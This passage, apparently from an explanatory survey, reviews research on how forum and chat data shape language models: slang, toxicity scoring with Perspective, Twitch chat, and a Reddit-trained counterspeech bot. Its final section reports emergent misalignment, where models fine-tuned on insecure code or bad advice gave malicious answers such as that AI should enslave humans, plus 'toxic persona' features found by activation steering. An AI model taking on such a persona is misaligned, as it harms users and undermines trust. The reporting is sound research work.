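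Myntti and colleagues then combined registers in equal parts. A mixture of instructions, descriptions and documents that mixed instruction with information scored 46.6%. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5%, the best in the study. Also adding narrative lowered it to 47.2%, and adding forum discussions then lowered it to 46.4%.

Myntti and colleagues point out that the drop in the last step may come from having less of the better registers, so it doesn't show that forum text does harm. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so when forum text took up a sixth of the mixture, each of the other registers fell from a fifth to a sixth. The researchers trained only one model on each mixture, so a difference of less than a point may also be partly chance. The mixture with forum text still did better than the unsorted web text.

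The benchmarks don't measure conversation, a more serious objection that also applies to Ai2's test of Reddit formats. The closest is SIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations, and no model gained more than about three points on it during training. Myntti and colleagues accept this objection for song lyrics, since none of the tests measures poetic ability and the lyrics model was therefore bound to look bad. Likewise, a model that had learned from forums how to take turns, or how to tell a joke from a complaint, would have gained almost nothing on these tests.

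The researchers also never examined how their models write, so the experiment shows how register affects exam-style ability but not how it affects the register of a model's own text. Developers use benchmarks like these to choose their training data, so they can exclude forum text without anyone having measured what it contributes to conversation.

### Why assistants don't sound like forums

If a few words of slang can call up forum writing, a chatbot that receives a slangy message might be expected to answer in kind. Finished assistants usually reply in tidy paragraphs, and post-training is the likely reason. It teaches the model from a great many examples in which a polite, complete, correctly punctuated reply follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In terms of the mixture, that marker is a very strong cue for one register, and it is present in every conversation. The user's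 slang has to compete with it. (Post-training also changes the parameters themselves, so this is only a way of picturing it.)

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' writing differs from human writing in five registers: transcribed conversation, introductions to academic papers, wikiHow instructions, stories from an online writing forum, and BBC news. They tested seven open models that had been instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned on requests and good answers. Each prompt described the situation, such as the speakers and the topic, without quoting the human text. A program then measured 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in each text, including word length and the use of past-tense verbs.

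To compare a set of human texts with a set of model texts, the researchers used a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is

MMD² = (average similarity of human texts to each other) + (average similarity of model texts to each other) − 2 × (average similarity of human texts to model texts)

If people and the model use the features the same way, the three averages match and the distance is zero. Two random samples of human text differ a little by chance, but in every register that difference stayed below about 0.0025 in nearly all draws.

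All seven models fell outside the human range in all five registers. Conversation was much harder for them than wikiHow instructions. Their conversations were less personally involved than real ones, with longer words and more nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("improvement" where a speaker might say "get better"). Including up to three human examples in the prompt helped a little in some cases, but no model came within the human range. Larger models weren't consistently closer. The two Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, came closest in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus, with 70 billion, came closest in academic writing and instructions.

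Nieth and colleagues offer instruction tuning as one explanation, but they can't show this from their own data because they tested no base models. They cite earlier work in which a version of Llama without instruction tuning produced text much closer to human writing, although that model was continuing a passage of human text, which gave it an example of the right register.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write replies in the style of particular users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones, a task on which guessing would score 50%. When the prompt contained a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. Base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect,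 and instruction-tuned models were easier. This fits the idea that post-training moves a model away from the register of social media.

Pagan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Including ten of the user's real replies in the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant earlier posts by the user lowered it by another 2 to 10. Describing the user's personality and style made almost no difference, or made detection slightly easier.

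Fine-tuning on the users' replies tended to help the instruction-tuned models but made some of the base models easier to detect. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), a project on German and English posts, cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models simulated social media users better than prompted ones. It hypothesized that fine-tuning would reduce the differences between simulated and real users without removing them. The results of Pagan and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on which model a developer starts from, because an assistant has a default register to unlearn and a base model has much less of one.

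The settings that made model replies hardest to detect also made them less similar in meaning to the person's actual reply. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. Toxicity scores and emotional tone still distinguished model replies from human ones after hashtags and emojis no longer did.

*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested whether participants could tell whole Reddit threads from threads written by models told to behave like Reddit users. Many participants remarked that the artificial threads were too polite and formal, and had no slang or profanity. Participants found threads by Llama 3 70B significantly harder to tell from real ones than threads by GPT-4o, so the default register differs between assistants.

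### Recognising slang and inventing it

A model can learn the general tone of forums from almost any of them, but it has to learn slang largely word by word. Understanding a slang word is easier than using one well. Wu and Sun (2025) tested both abilities in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*. In the recognition test, models chose among four definitions for a slang word in a sentence. GPT-4o was right 98.9% of the time for words from the Online Slang Dictionary and 91.3% for slang from subtitles. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 91.0% and 84.4%.

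These scores probably overstate the models' ability. The sentence contains clues, wrong answers may be easy to rule out, and the dictionary is public, so its entries may have been in the training data. Scores can also depend on the source of the test sentences. *Far Out* (2026) tested seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on Australian and Indian English slang. The larger models' performance depended more on whether the sentences came from the web or were machine-generated, with gaps of up to 0.1.

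For the production test, Wu and Sun had GPT-4o and Llama 3 invent slang and compared the results with 9,115 dictionary entries. People's slang is split fairly evenly between new words and old words with new meanings, such as the gamers' "threw". The models mostly produced new words. GPT-4o's new words were also more elaborate, averaging 2.6 meaningful parts when it chose its own meanings, compared with 2.0 for human coinages.

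The subjects differed even more. Human slang was often about sex, money and insults or swearing, while GPT-4o's definitions were full of words such as "energy", "excitement" and "laughter". Wu and Sun suggest that post-training may steer models away from anything offensive, which is plausible, but they had no base model to compare with GPT-4o.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sets of 1,000 slang entries, holding back a fifth for validation. The model's score for choosing definitions barely moved, from 91.0% to at most 91.4%. The words it invented changed more. Their average number of parts rose from 1.70 to 2.04 after training on coinages that GPT-4o had made up freely, and to 1.81 after training on human coinages. So a small dataset can change the slang a model invents without teaching it much about slang in general. The source of the examples also matters, since a developer who fills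 out a chat log with machine-written messages may pass on the style of the model that wrote them.

Models form new words more like people do when they are given the same parts to work with. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) gave 21 models the parts from which Korean speakers had formed new words. In 82% of cases, the models combined them by the same method as people, such as blending. They produced the exact human word less often. The proprietary models did so 37% of the time on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.6, did so 63% of the time.

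The same researchers simulated small communities, each with four copies of one model that talked over twelve episodes. Without help, the groups settled on a new word in only 8% to 24% of sessions across the three models tested. Adding a realistic social setting and a reminder of how Korean words form raised this to 88% to 94%. Abbreviations made up 32% of the words that groups formed, twice the share among the human words for the same things. Some of that came from the instructions, because a reminder that mentioned only shortening raised the share to 44%. The simulation covered 25 words, so it gives only a rough idea of how models might develop slang among themselves.

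### Words that mean something else in the community

Much slang consists of ordinary words, which makes it hard to choose the right meaning. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, studied English slang from LGBTQ communities, where "bear", "tea" and "drag" have meanings that outsiders may not know. They searched Urban Dictionary, a site where users define slang, for sentences containing any of 118 terms. Even there, the word had some other meaning in 58% of the 3,184 sentences they found.

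The researchers asked four models to define queer slang and checked 200 answers from two of them by hand. Given only the word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 64%. The models tended to give the everyday meaning of words like "bear". They did better when the researchers added a sentence containing the word and told them the task was to define queer slang. In the checked sample, Claude was then right every time, and Llama was right 90% of the time and partly right otherwise.

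This is what we would expect from the mixture. Without context, the model gives the most common meaning, and one sentence of context can be enough to change that. In the hand-checked comparison, however, the improved prompt added both the sentence and the label "queer slang", so their effects can't be separated there. Automatic scores for all four models suggest that either one helps by itself, though the differences were small. Even with context, some definitions had the right core meaning but omitted that a term came from Black or Latino queer communities, or that it could be hurtful when outsiders used it.

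Memorising more of the source text didn't obviously help models define slang. In a test of whether models could pick out the original wording of the Urban Dictionary sentences, the estimated rate of memorisation was 57% to 62% for Claude and no more than 17% for any of the open models. Yet all four models had similar automatic scores for their definitions.

### How slang goes out of date

Kim and colleagues tested how well models know words coined before and after their cutoff, the date their training data ends. They collected 4,271 Korean neologisms from news, messenger chat, video comments and other sources, and estimated when each first appeared. Given only the word, the proprietary models correctly defined 34.7% of neologisms from before their cutoff and 11.1% of those from after it. For the open models, the figures were 11.1% and 1.1%.

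The decline in models' knowledge of new words starts before the training cutoff. In a closer analysis of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words that appeared in its cutoff year, probably because new words have had little time to spread and the training data contains few examples of them. A model with a recent cutoff may therefore not know recent slang.

Colloquial words were the hardest to define. Given only the word, the proprietary models defined 27% of them, compared with 37% of institutional terms. Half of the colloquial words were blends or abbreviations, which obscure the original words that would explain them. For example, *gapbunssa*, which means a sudden awkward silence, keeps only one syllable from each of three words.

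*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 Korean neologisms that had appeared in the news since 2020. Average scores on most tasks were only around 30 to 50 out of 100, even though most of the models were released after many of the words had appeared. Lee and colleagues suggest that the words' rarity, as well as their newness, may be to blame. Rarity affects community slang in particular, because a word can be common in one Discord server and almost absent from a web crawl.

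Context makes up for part of the loss. When Kim and colleagues added one sentence that used the word, the proprietary models' score on words from after the cutoff rose from 11.1% to 31.2%. The models did better still, at 83.3%, when choosing which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence. Web search also helped but did not make up for all of the loss. A chatbot can therefore follow a conversation that contains new slang even when it can't explain the slang if asked, and it is unlikely to use such words unprompted.

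For a bot trained on chat logs, the cutoff is the last day of the log. The MOONMOON model was trained on messages up to September 2022, so it will keep using the jokes and emotes of 2021 and 2022 unless someone retrains it or adds newer chat to its context.

Tools that classify chat also become outdated as slang changes. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 language models on detecting hate speech, using two versions of each sentence, one of which contained a neologism. Six of the models changed their classification between versions more than 10% of the time, even though their training data partly overlapped with the period the new words came from. A toxicity score for a chat log can therefore depend on whether the classifier has learned slang as recent as the log's.

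## How much toxicity community data adds

For most of the past decade, researchers who wanted to measure toxicity used Perspective, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores short texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter pretraining data. Much of the evidence on toxic output therefore depends on how one company's classifier works.

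### Turning scores into rates

Researchers usually summarise the toxicity scores of many outputs in one number, and the choice of summary can change which model appears more toxic. Suppose two chatbots write ten replies each. The first chatbot's replies all score 0.3, while the second's score 0.1 nine times and 0.9 once. The first has the higher average (0.30 against 0.18), but only the second has a reply above 0.5, a common threshold for calling a text toxic.

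For a public chatbot, an occasional terrible reply may matter more than the average. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, therefore measured the worst of several attempts. They collected 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and had models continue each opening 25 times. If T(x) is the toxicity score of a continuation x, their two measures are

expected maximum toxicity = average over openings of max(T(x₁), …, T(x₂₅))

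toxicity probability = share of openings for which max(T(x₁), …, T(x₂₅)) ≥ 0.5

Both measures rise with the number of attempts. If every continuation has the same independent chance p of scoring at least 0.5, the chance of getting at least one such continuation in 25 is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵. With p at 2.6%, this comes to 48%, which was GPT-2's toxicity probability on openings that were not toxic themselves. So the 48% doesn't mean that half of GPT-2's continuations were toxic. (Some openings are riskier than others, so GPT-2's real rate per continuation was probably above 2.6%, but the measure alone can't tell us by how much.)

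### Where the scores go wrong

Gehman and colleagues treated a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real community. In such a dataset, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is toxic. If only 2% of a chat log is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of even, and the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. This assumes that toxic messages look much the same in both collections, and that harmless ones do too, but it shows why a score of 0.9 on a chat message doesn't mean a 90% chance that the message is toxic.

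Perspective also scores each text without information about who wrote it or to whom. Hartmann and colleagues collect the resulting errors. The classifier tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English and of reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a targeted group have adopted for themselves. It has flagged people arguing against hate, and it misses hateful messages that rely on background knowledge instead of offensive words. Scores also differ between languages, and one abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Because the classifier overrates some texts and underrates others, no fixed correction can turn a community's average score into its real level of hostility.

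People disagree about what is toxic, partly according to whether a message is about them. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) contains ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Six people rated each post, three of them from the group the post was about. Group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, though for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw.

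Suvarna and colleagues found that Perspective's ratings matched the group members' labels 58.6% of the time. About 40% of the posts in the dataset were toxic, so a program that always answered "not toxic" would have done about as well. The classifiers did no better on posts with a comment before and after. Perspective scored 57.3% on these posts, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 65.2%, compared with 69.7% on the full test set. These results may not apply to real group chats, because a language model wrote the original posts and GPT-4o wrote the surrounding comments.

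*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) compared Perspective with human labels on 982 texts, a little under half of them toxic. Perspective was right 50% of the time, even with the threshold that had worked best on a separate set of examples (0.20). RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model than today's chatbots, reached 79% after the researchers fine-tuned it on their own labels. Some of the difference comes from definitions. Atil and colleagues counted hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment as toxic, and they point out that a swear word in a compliment is none of these.

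Scores from different years may not be comparable either, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when an earlier team rescored the openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, reducing the number of toxic openings by a net 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a widely used benchmark. A new model could therefore look safer than an old one only because Jigsaw had updated the classifier in between.

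Researchers will soon be unable to repeat these measurements because Jigsaw is shutting down the Perspective API. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and the company won't help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to give researchers a fixed point of comparison. The obvious replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's training data, and OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name.

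### Toxicity in 20 million Twitch messages

A language model can judge messages in place of Perspective, and can take the surrounding chat into account. Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, downloaded 20.2 million messages from 4,452 recorded streams of 14 games. They set aside greetings, bot announcements and other plainly harmless messages. For each remaining message they gave Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the previous ten seconds of chat and Twitch's own definitions of harmful content. Phi-4 labelled 2.4% of all messages as toxic, with large differences between games:

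| Game | Category in the study | Toxic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | Single-player shooter | 4.0% |
| League of Legends | Team battle arena | 3.3% |
| Dota 2 | Team battle arena | 2.8% |
| Path of Exile | Online role-playing | 2.5% |
| Valorant | Multiplayer shooter | 2.5% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Multiplayer shooter | 2.0% |
| Trackmania | Sports | 1.4% |
| Minecraft | Online role-playing | 0.7% |

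A game's category does not reliably predict how toxic its chat is. Path of Exile and Minecraft are in the same category, but the rate of toxic messages is more than three times as high for Path of Exile. The Minecraft figure is based on only about 14,000 messages, the fewest of any game. A developer who trains on "Twitch data" could get quite different amounts of toxic text depending on which streamers are in the log.

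The content of the toxic messages also varied. Across the whole dataset, bullying was the main label for 61% of toxic messages, and discrimination of any sort for 12%. In the two single-player shooters, 34% of toxic messages were mainly aggression, meaning threats or encouragement of violence, compared with 12% in multiplayer shooters. Some of this difference may be measurement error. One message in the aggression class read "he deserves worse than just a shock". Phi-4 had the chat but not the video, so it couldn't tell whether viewers were threatening a real person or discussing a villain on screen.

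People also find game banter hard to judge. Three game researchers labelled a sample of 100 messages, half of them toxic and half not. Fuchs and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.53 between Phi-4 and a person and 0.55 between two people, so Phi-4 was about as reliable as another person. Neither was very reliable, since a kappa of 0.53 on a sample like this means agreement on roughly three-quarters of the messages.

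That leaves the overall rate of 2.4% uncertain. Phi-4 classified nearly 98% of messages as harmless, so if people would judge 2% of those toxic, the true rate would be almost twice as high. The comparison between games is more reliable if the model makes similar errors in each.

The recordings also contain only messages that Twitch's filters and the streamers' moderators left in place, so Fuchs and colleagues rightly warn that the data may understate how toxic viewers are. But these are the right messages for judging what a model would learn, because a hobbyist who downloads recorded chat gets the same moderated version.

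### Early evidence from GPT-2 and OPT

The toxicity of a training set matters only if it affects the model, and Gehman and colleagues tested this directly in 2020. They took about 150,000 web documents, sorted them by Perspective score, and continued GPT-2's pretraining on the non-toxic ones. They then trained another copy on the toxic ones. The table gives the toxicity probability of each version, with and without an opening to continue:

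| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Non-toxic opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After non-toxic documents | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After toxic documents | 93% | 77% | 96% |

The two retrained copies started from the same model, so the documents must explain most of the difference between them. The study used Perspective both to select the documents and to score the outputs, so some of the effect could reflect the classifier's quirks, but these are unlikely to account for the gap between 9% and 93%.

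The openings also had a strong effect. Even after training on non-toxic documents, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 59% of the toxic openings. When it was trained on toxic documents, the rate was 93% for toxic openings and 77% for ordinary ones. This fits the mixture described in the previous section, in which the opening lines help determine which part of its training text the model imitates.

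The non-toxic openings behind the 48% figure came from a sample with more toxic sentences than typical text. Gehman and colleagues collected equal numbers of sentences from four levels of toxicity, so half of the full sentences scored above 0.5. They then cut each sentence in two. Many of the non-toxic first halves therefore came from sentences that became toxic in the second half, and a model that predicts web text well should sometimes produce toxic text at the same point.

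The same team also scored the toxicity of GPT-2's original training data, which consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. About 4.3% of the documents were toxic. OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive subreddits, but at least 40,000 documents in the data had also been posted to r/The_Donald, which Reddit had placed under restricted access.

Meta trained its OPT models on data that included Reddit comments. In their 2022 report on OPT-175B, Meta's researchers suggested that unmoderated social media text had made the model more likely to produce toxic language. That was a reasonable guess, but they had no version of the model trained without Reddit comments to compare it with.

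### Adding Reddit replies to a moderation bot

In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tried to build a bot that answers toxic comments with polite counterspeech, a reply that challenges the comment or calms the discussion. They used a version of Llama 2 13B that already followed instructions, and tested it on 128 toxic comments from five subreddits about US politics.

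The researchers compared 36 configurations, each with a different combination of training data and context. Three sets of training data were available for fine-tuning:

- MultiCONAN, with 500 pairs of hateful messages and carefully edited answers
- 2,974 toxic Reddit comments, each with an intervention that a person had written in reply
- ordinary pairs of comments and replies from the five political subreddits (about 7,500 in the main text of the paper, about 5,000 in its appendix)

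Other configurations changed only the prompt, by adding the preceding messages in the thread, ten earlier posts by the same user, or a summary of the user's style and interests. A factorial design like this one varies several factors in combination, so researchers can estimate the effect of each while the others vary. However, Cima and colleagues didn't test every combination, and every model trained on the ordinary Reddit pairs had also trained on MultiCONAN.

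They counted a reply as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on Perspective. They also checked whether it had the form of a moderator's message, such as an appeal to a rule or a request addressed to the commenter:

| Fine-tuning data | Thread and user's posts in prompt | Toxic replies | Replies without a moderator's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | 0% |
| None | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| MultiCONAN | No | 0.8% | 82.8% |
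| MultiCONAN and Reddit pairs | No | 13.3% | 80.5% |
| MultiCONAN and Reddit pairs | Yes | 8.6% | 90.6% |

Adding the Reddit pairs raised the number of toxic replies from 1 in 128 (0.8%) to 17 in 128 (13.3%). This multiplied the odds of a toxic reply (the probability that a reply is toxic divided by the probability that it isn't) by about 19. A statistical model of all the configurations gave a smaller estimate, with the Reddit pairs multiplying the odds by 4.7.

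The toxic replies seem to have come from training rather than from imitating the user in the prompt. For models trained on the Reddit pairs, the share of toxic replies fell from 9.9% to 7.6% when ten of the user's posts were added to the prompt, whereas imitation should have raised it. The model without fine-tuning produced no toxic replies in any of the configurations that Cima and colleagues chose for human rating, even when its prompt included the thread and the user's earlier posts.

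The training data makes this plausible. Of the ordinary Reddit pairs, 19.4% scored above the toxicity threshold, compared with 5.0% of MultiCONAN and 1.5% of the written interventions. Cima and colleagues had instructed the model to answer respectfully, but it had learned from the Reddit pairs how people reply in political arguments.

Average toxicity scores rank the training sets differently. Training on MultiCONAN alone gave an average of 0.119. Adding the ordinary Reddit pairs raised it to 0.176, while adding the written interventions raised it to 0.285, although hardly any of the intervention data had scored as toxic. One possible reason is that people who object to an insult often name it, which could give many replies a middling score without taking them over 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the averages would blame the wrong dataset for the openly toxic replies.

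### How the register changed

Fine-tuning most often changed the models' register. Before fine-tuning, replies averaged 73 tokens and usually included a greeting and a reminder to be respectful. Afterward they averaged 17 tokens, and the average number of sentences per reply fell from 5.6 to 1.4. The share of replies that appealed to a norm, such as by asking for respect, fell from 96% to 20%. One model trained on the Reddit pairs answered a comment about a political slogan with "I think it's more about the color than anything else," which is a normal forum reply but does nothing to moderate the discussion.

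The 500 MultiCONAN pairs were enough to remove the moderator's form from more than four-fifths of replies, probably because their answers argue against a hateful claim without addressing the person who made it. Reddit was therefore not the main cause of this change. The Reddit pairs moved the style of the replies closer to that of the toxic comments. Cima and colleagues measured the distance between the two styles with a program that counts features of grammar. The distance was 25.4 for models trained on the Reddit pairs, 28.8 for the other fine-tuned models and 29.0 for those without fine-tuning.

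About 4,800 people rated replies from seven of the configurations. They found the fine-tuned models' replies less artificial, but also less suitable as counterspeech and less persuasive. The researchers showed them only the 20 most typical replies from each configuration, none of which scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The raters therefore did not check the 17 replies behind the 13.3% figure, which depends entirely on Perspective's scores.

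There are other reasons not to generalise from that figure. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may stay polite more reliably after fine-tuning. Cima and colleagues also ran the configurations on the more recent Qwen3-8B, but compared only average scores. The Reddit pairs came from political communities, one of which Reddit banned in 2020, and a houseplant forum would presumably supply far fewer insults. Adding thousands of pairs to a set of 500 also means much more fine-tuning, which may account for some of the effect. The written interventions offer a partial check on this, because they also added thousands of examples and the statistical analysis didn't link them to replies above the toxicity threshold.

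Because Llama 2 was already an assistant, the experiment can't show what the same text does during pretraining, when it is one source among many. Other experiments test this by adding set amounts of 4chan text to the pretraining data.

### Polite agreement with offensive messages

A chatbot's reply can do harm without containing an offensive word if it agrees with an offensive message. One message in the first section called for excluding players from a certain country, claiming they lacked the intelligence for the game. If a chatbot answered "Good point, I think most people would agree", Perspective would probably give the reply a very low toxicity score, because a score for the reply alone doesn't take into account the message it agrees with.

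For *Just Say No* (2021), researchers collected 2,000 Reddit conversations and added replies by two dialogue models. Crowdworkers labelled each conversation for offensive language and for stance, meaning whether a reply agreed with what came before. Reddit users agreed much more often with offensive messages than with others. The researchers suggest that people gather in communities that share their views, so those who read an offensive comment often sympathize with it. People who object may also not reply, in which case the log would contain more agreement than the community feels.

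The dialogue models had the same tendency, which the researchers attribute to training on such conversations. This explanation is plausible, but the models date from 2021, and an assistant with modern post-training may behave differently.

Gehman and colleagues scored only the continuations, and Cima and colleagues only the replies, so neither toxicity count would include polite agreement with hateful text. One of the Reddit-trained models answered a comment with "I'm sorry but I don't see how your statement is hateful." Depending on the comment, that reply could endorse hate or fairly correct the commenter. Here the commenter had sworn about the idea of forgiving political opponents, so the reply was arguably a fair correction.

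Detecting agreement with an offensive message requires a classifier that takes both the message and the reply as input. *Just Say No* trained such classifiers on its labelled conversations. It also fine-tuned dialogue models on safe replies that took a neutral stance, which made agreement less common but didn't eliminate it.

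## From borrowed style to persona and conduct

A chatbot trained on gamers' messages may pick up their swearing, which is a matter of style, and still give sound medical advice. It may also learn to answer medical questions with jokes, or to mock the people who ask them, which is a matter of conduct. Community chat logs contain their writers' attitudes as well as their vocabulary. It is harder to establish whether a model that learns the vocabulary also adopts the attitudes, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of text.

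### The persona account

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of nurses, comedians, internet trolls and fan fiction villains. To do this, it has to learn something about which traits go together. For example, it helps to know that a troll who has just insulted one stranger will probably insult another. Post-training then teaches the model which character should play the assistant.

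*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes the persona selection model, in which each reply in the training data is evidence about who the assistant is. On this view, if the assistant does one bad thing in training, the language model will predict other bad behavior from it, because a "person who does one is more likely to do the other".

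The Bayes calculation used earlier for Reddit and other sources also works for characters. Suppose a model starts with three candidates for the assistant role, with these invented shares:

| Character | Starting share | After one answer full of swearing | After one piece of deliberately bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 98.9% | 47.3% | 49.5% |
| Friendly person who swears | 1.0% | 47.9% | 0.5% |
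| Malicious person | 0.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% |

Under the table's assumptions, the friendly person and the malicious one are both 100 times as likely to swear as the professional, and the malicious person is 1,000 times as likely as either of the others to give deliberately bad advice.

Swearing alone raises the malicious person's share from 0.1% to 4.8%, although the answer did no harm. But suppose the answers are also correct and useful, and a malicious person would give such answers only half as often as the friendly one. Ten of them would then cut the malicious person's odds against the friendly one by a factor of about 1,000. If the persona account is right, rude but helpful training text should mostly produce a rude but helpful chatbot. (Like the calculation for sources, this is an idealisation.)

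### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the persona account comes from fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

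Researchers call this emergent misalignment: broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause it. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for security holes, for example to teach a class. The assistant's code was the same in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. (Researchers have since tried to use this as a safeguard, called inoculation, by adding a harmless reason for the bad behaviour to the training prompts.)

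Models the researchers fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned either. This also fits the persona account, since a person who does whatever they are told may not wish anyone harm.

Emergent misalignment also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't depend on post-training. It was stronger when the test questions resembled the training data. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them as Python strings. A chatbot trained on Discord logs could likewise behave well in a formal test but worse in a busy channel.

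### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that learns to describe each list as a combination of a few features from a large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features and used 64 for each token. Many such features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm.

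They gave the same 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most. Then they tested each one by activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the list of activations, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If a feature causes misalignment, adding it to the original model should produce malicious answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model should reduce them.

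Ten features passed this test most clearly. The researchers named the strongest one "toxic persona". In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chatbot logs, it was active on prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

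Six of the other nine features involved sarcasm or something close to it, including joking bad advice and scathing reviews. This makes the study relevant to forums, where a sincere question often gets a sarcastic answer. Before fine-tuning, LaMDA gave this kind of answer when it replied "Uranium." to a question about a kidney infection. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on obviously wrong health advice, it became broadly misaligned and sometimes gave absurd or satirical answers.

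A partly bad dataset can also have this effect. Subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment once it made up 25% of a mixture with correct advice, while insecure code had to make up 75% of its mixture to cause misalignment. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, before any misaligned answers appeared, so monitoring it might help developers screen their data.

The change was also easy to reverse. After the misaligned model was trained on about 120 examples of secure code, almost none of its answers were misaligned. A developer could try something similar by training a chat-tuned model on ordinary assistant replies, but the experiment doesn't show that this would work for habits learned from chat.

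In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Steering Google's Gemma 3 27B with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. Steering with random features had almost no effect in the three models where the researchers tested it.

### Training a chatbot to swear

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a LessWrong post by the user megasilverfist, tests something close to the rude but helpful case. One model wrote factual answers about topics taken from Wikipedia article titles, and another rewrote them with frequent swearing, under instructions to keep the facts and the helpfulness. Two models then rejected any rewrites that were hostile to the reader or added new claims, which left about 2,000 answers.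 megasilverfist fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rewritten answers and another on the originals, then asked both models the questions from the first study of emergent misalignment.

The copy trained on swearing became much ruder and somewhat less coherent. Many of its answers were odd or selfish without being malicious. When the prompt offered to grant a wish, one answer was a body that could experience the physical world, and another was conversations about the television series *Breaking Bad*. Answers about ruling the world often included left-wing policies, such as a global minimum wage.

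megasilverfist read the 75 answers that the judge, another language model, had rated most misaligned. Only 10 were clearly malicious and 2 more were selfish without malice, which leaves 63 that were neither. The copy trained on the original answers gave no malicious answers. Even the harmful replies seemed closer to those of an unpleasant person than to the cartoonish evil of the models trained on insecure code. This is roughly what the persona account predicts, though 10 malicious answers are still more than none.

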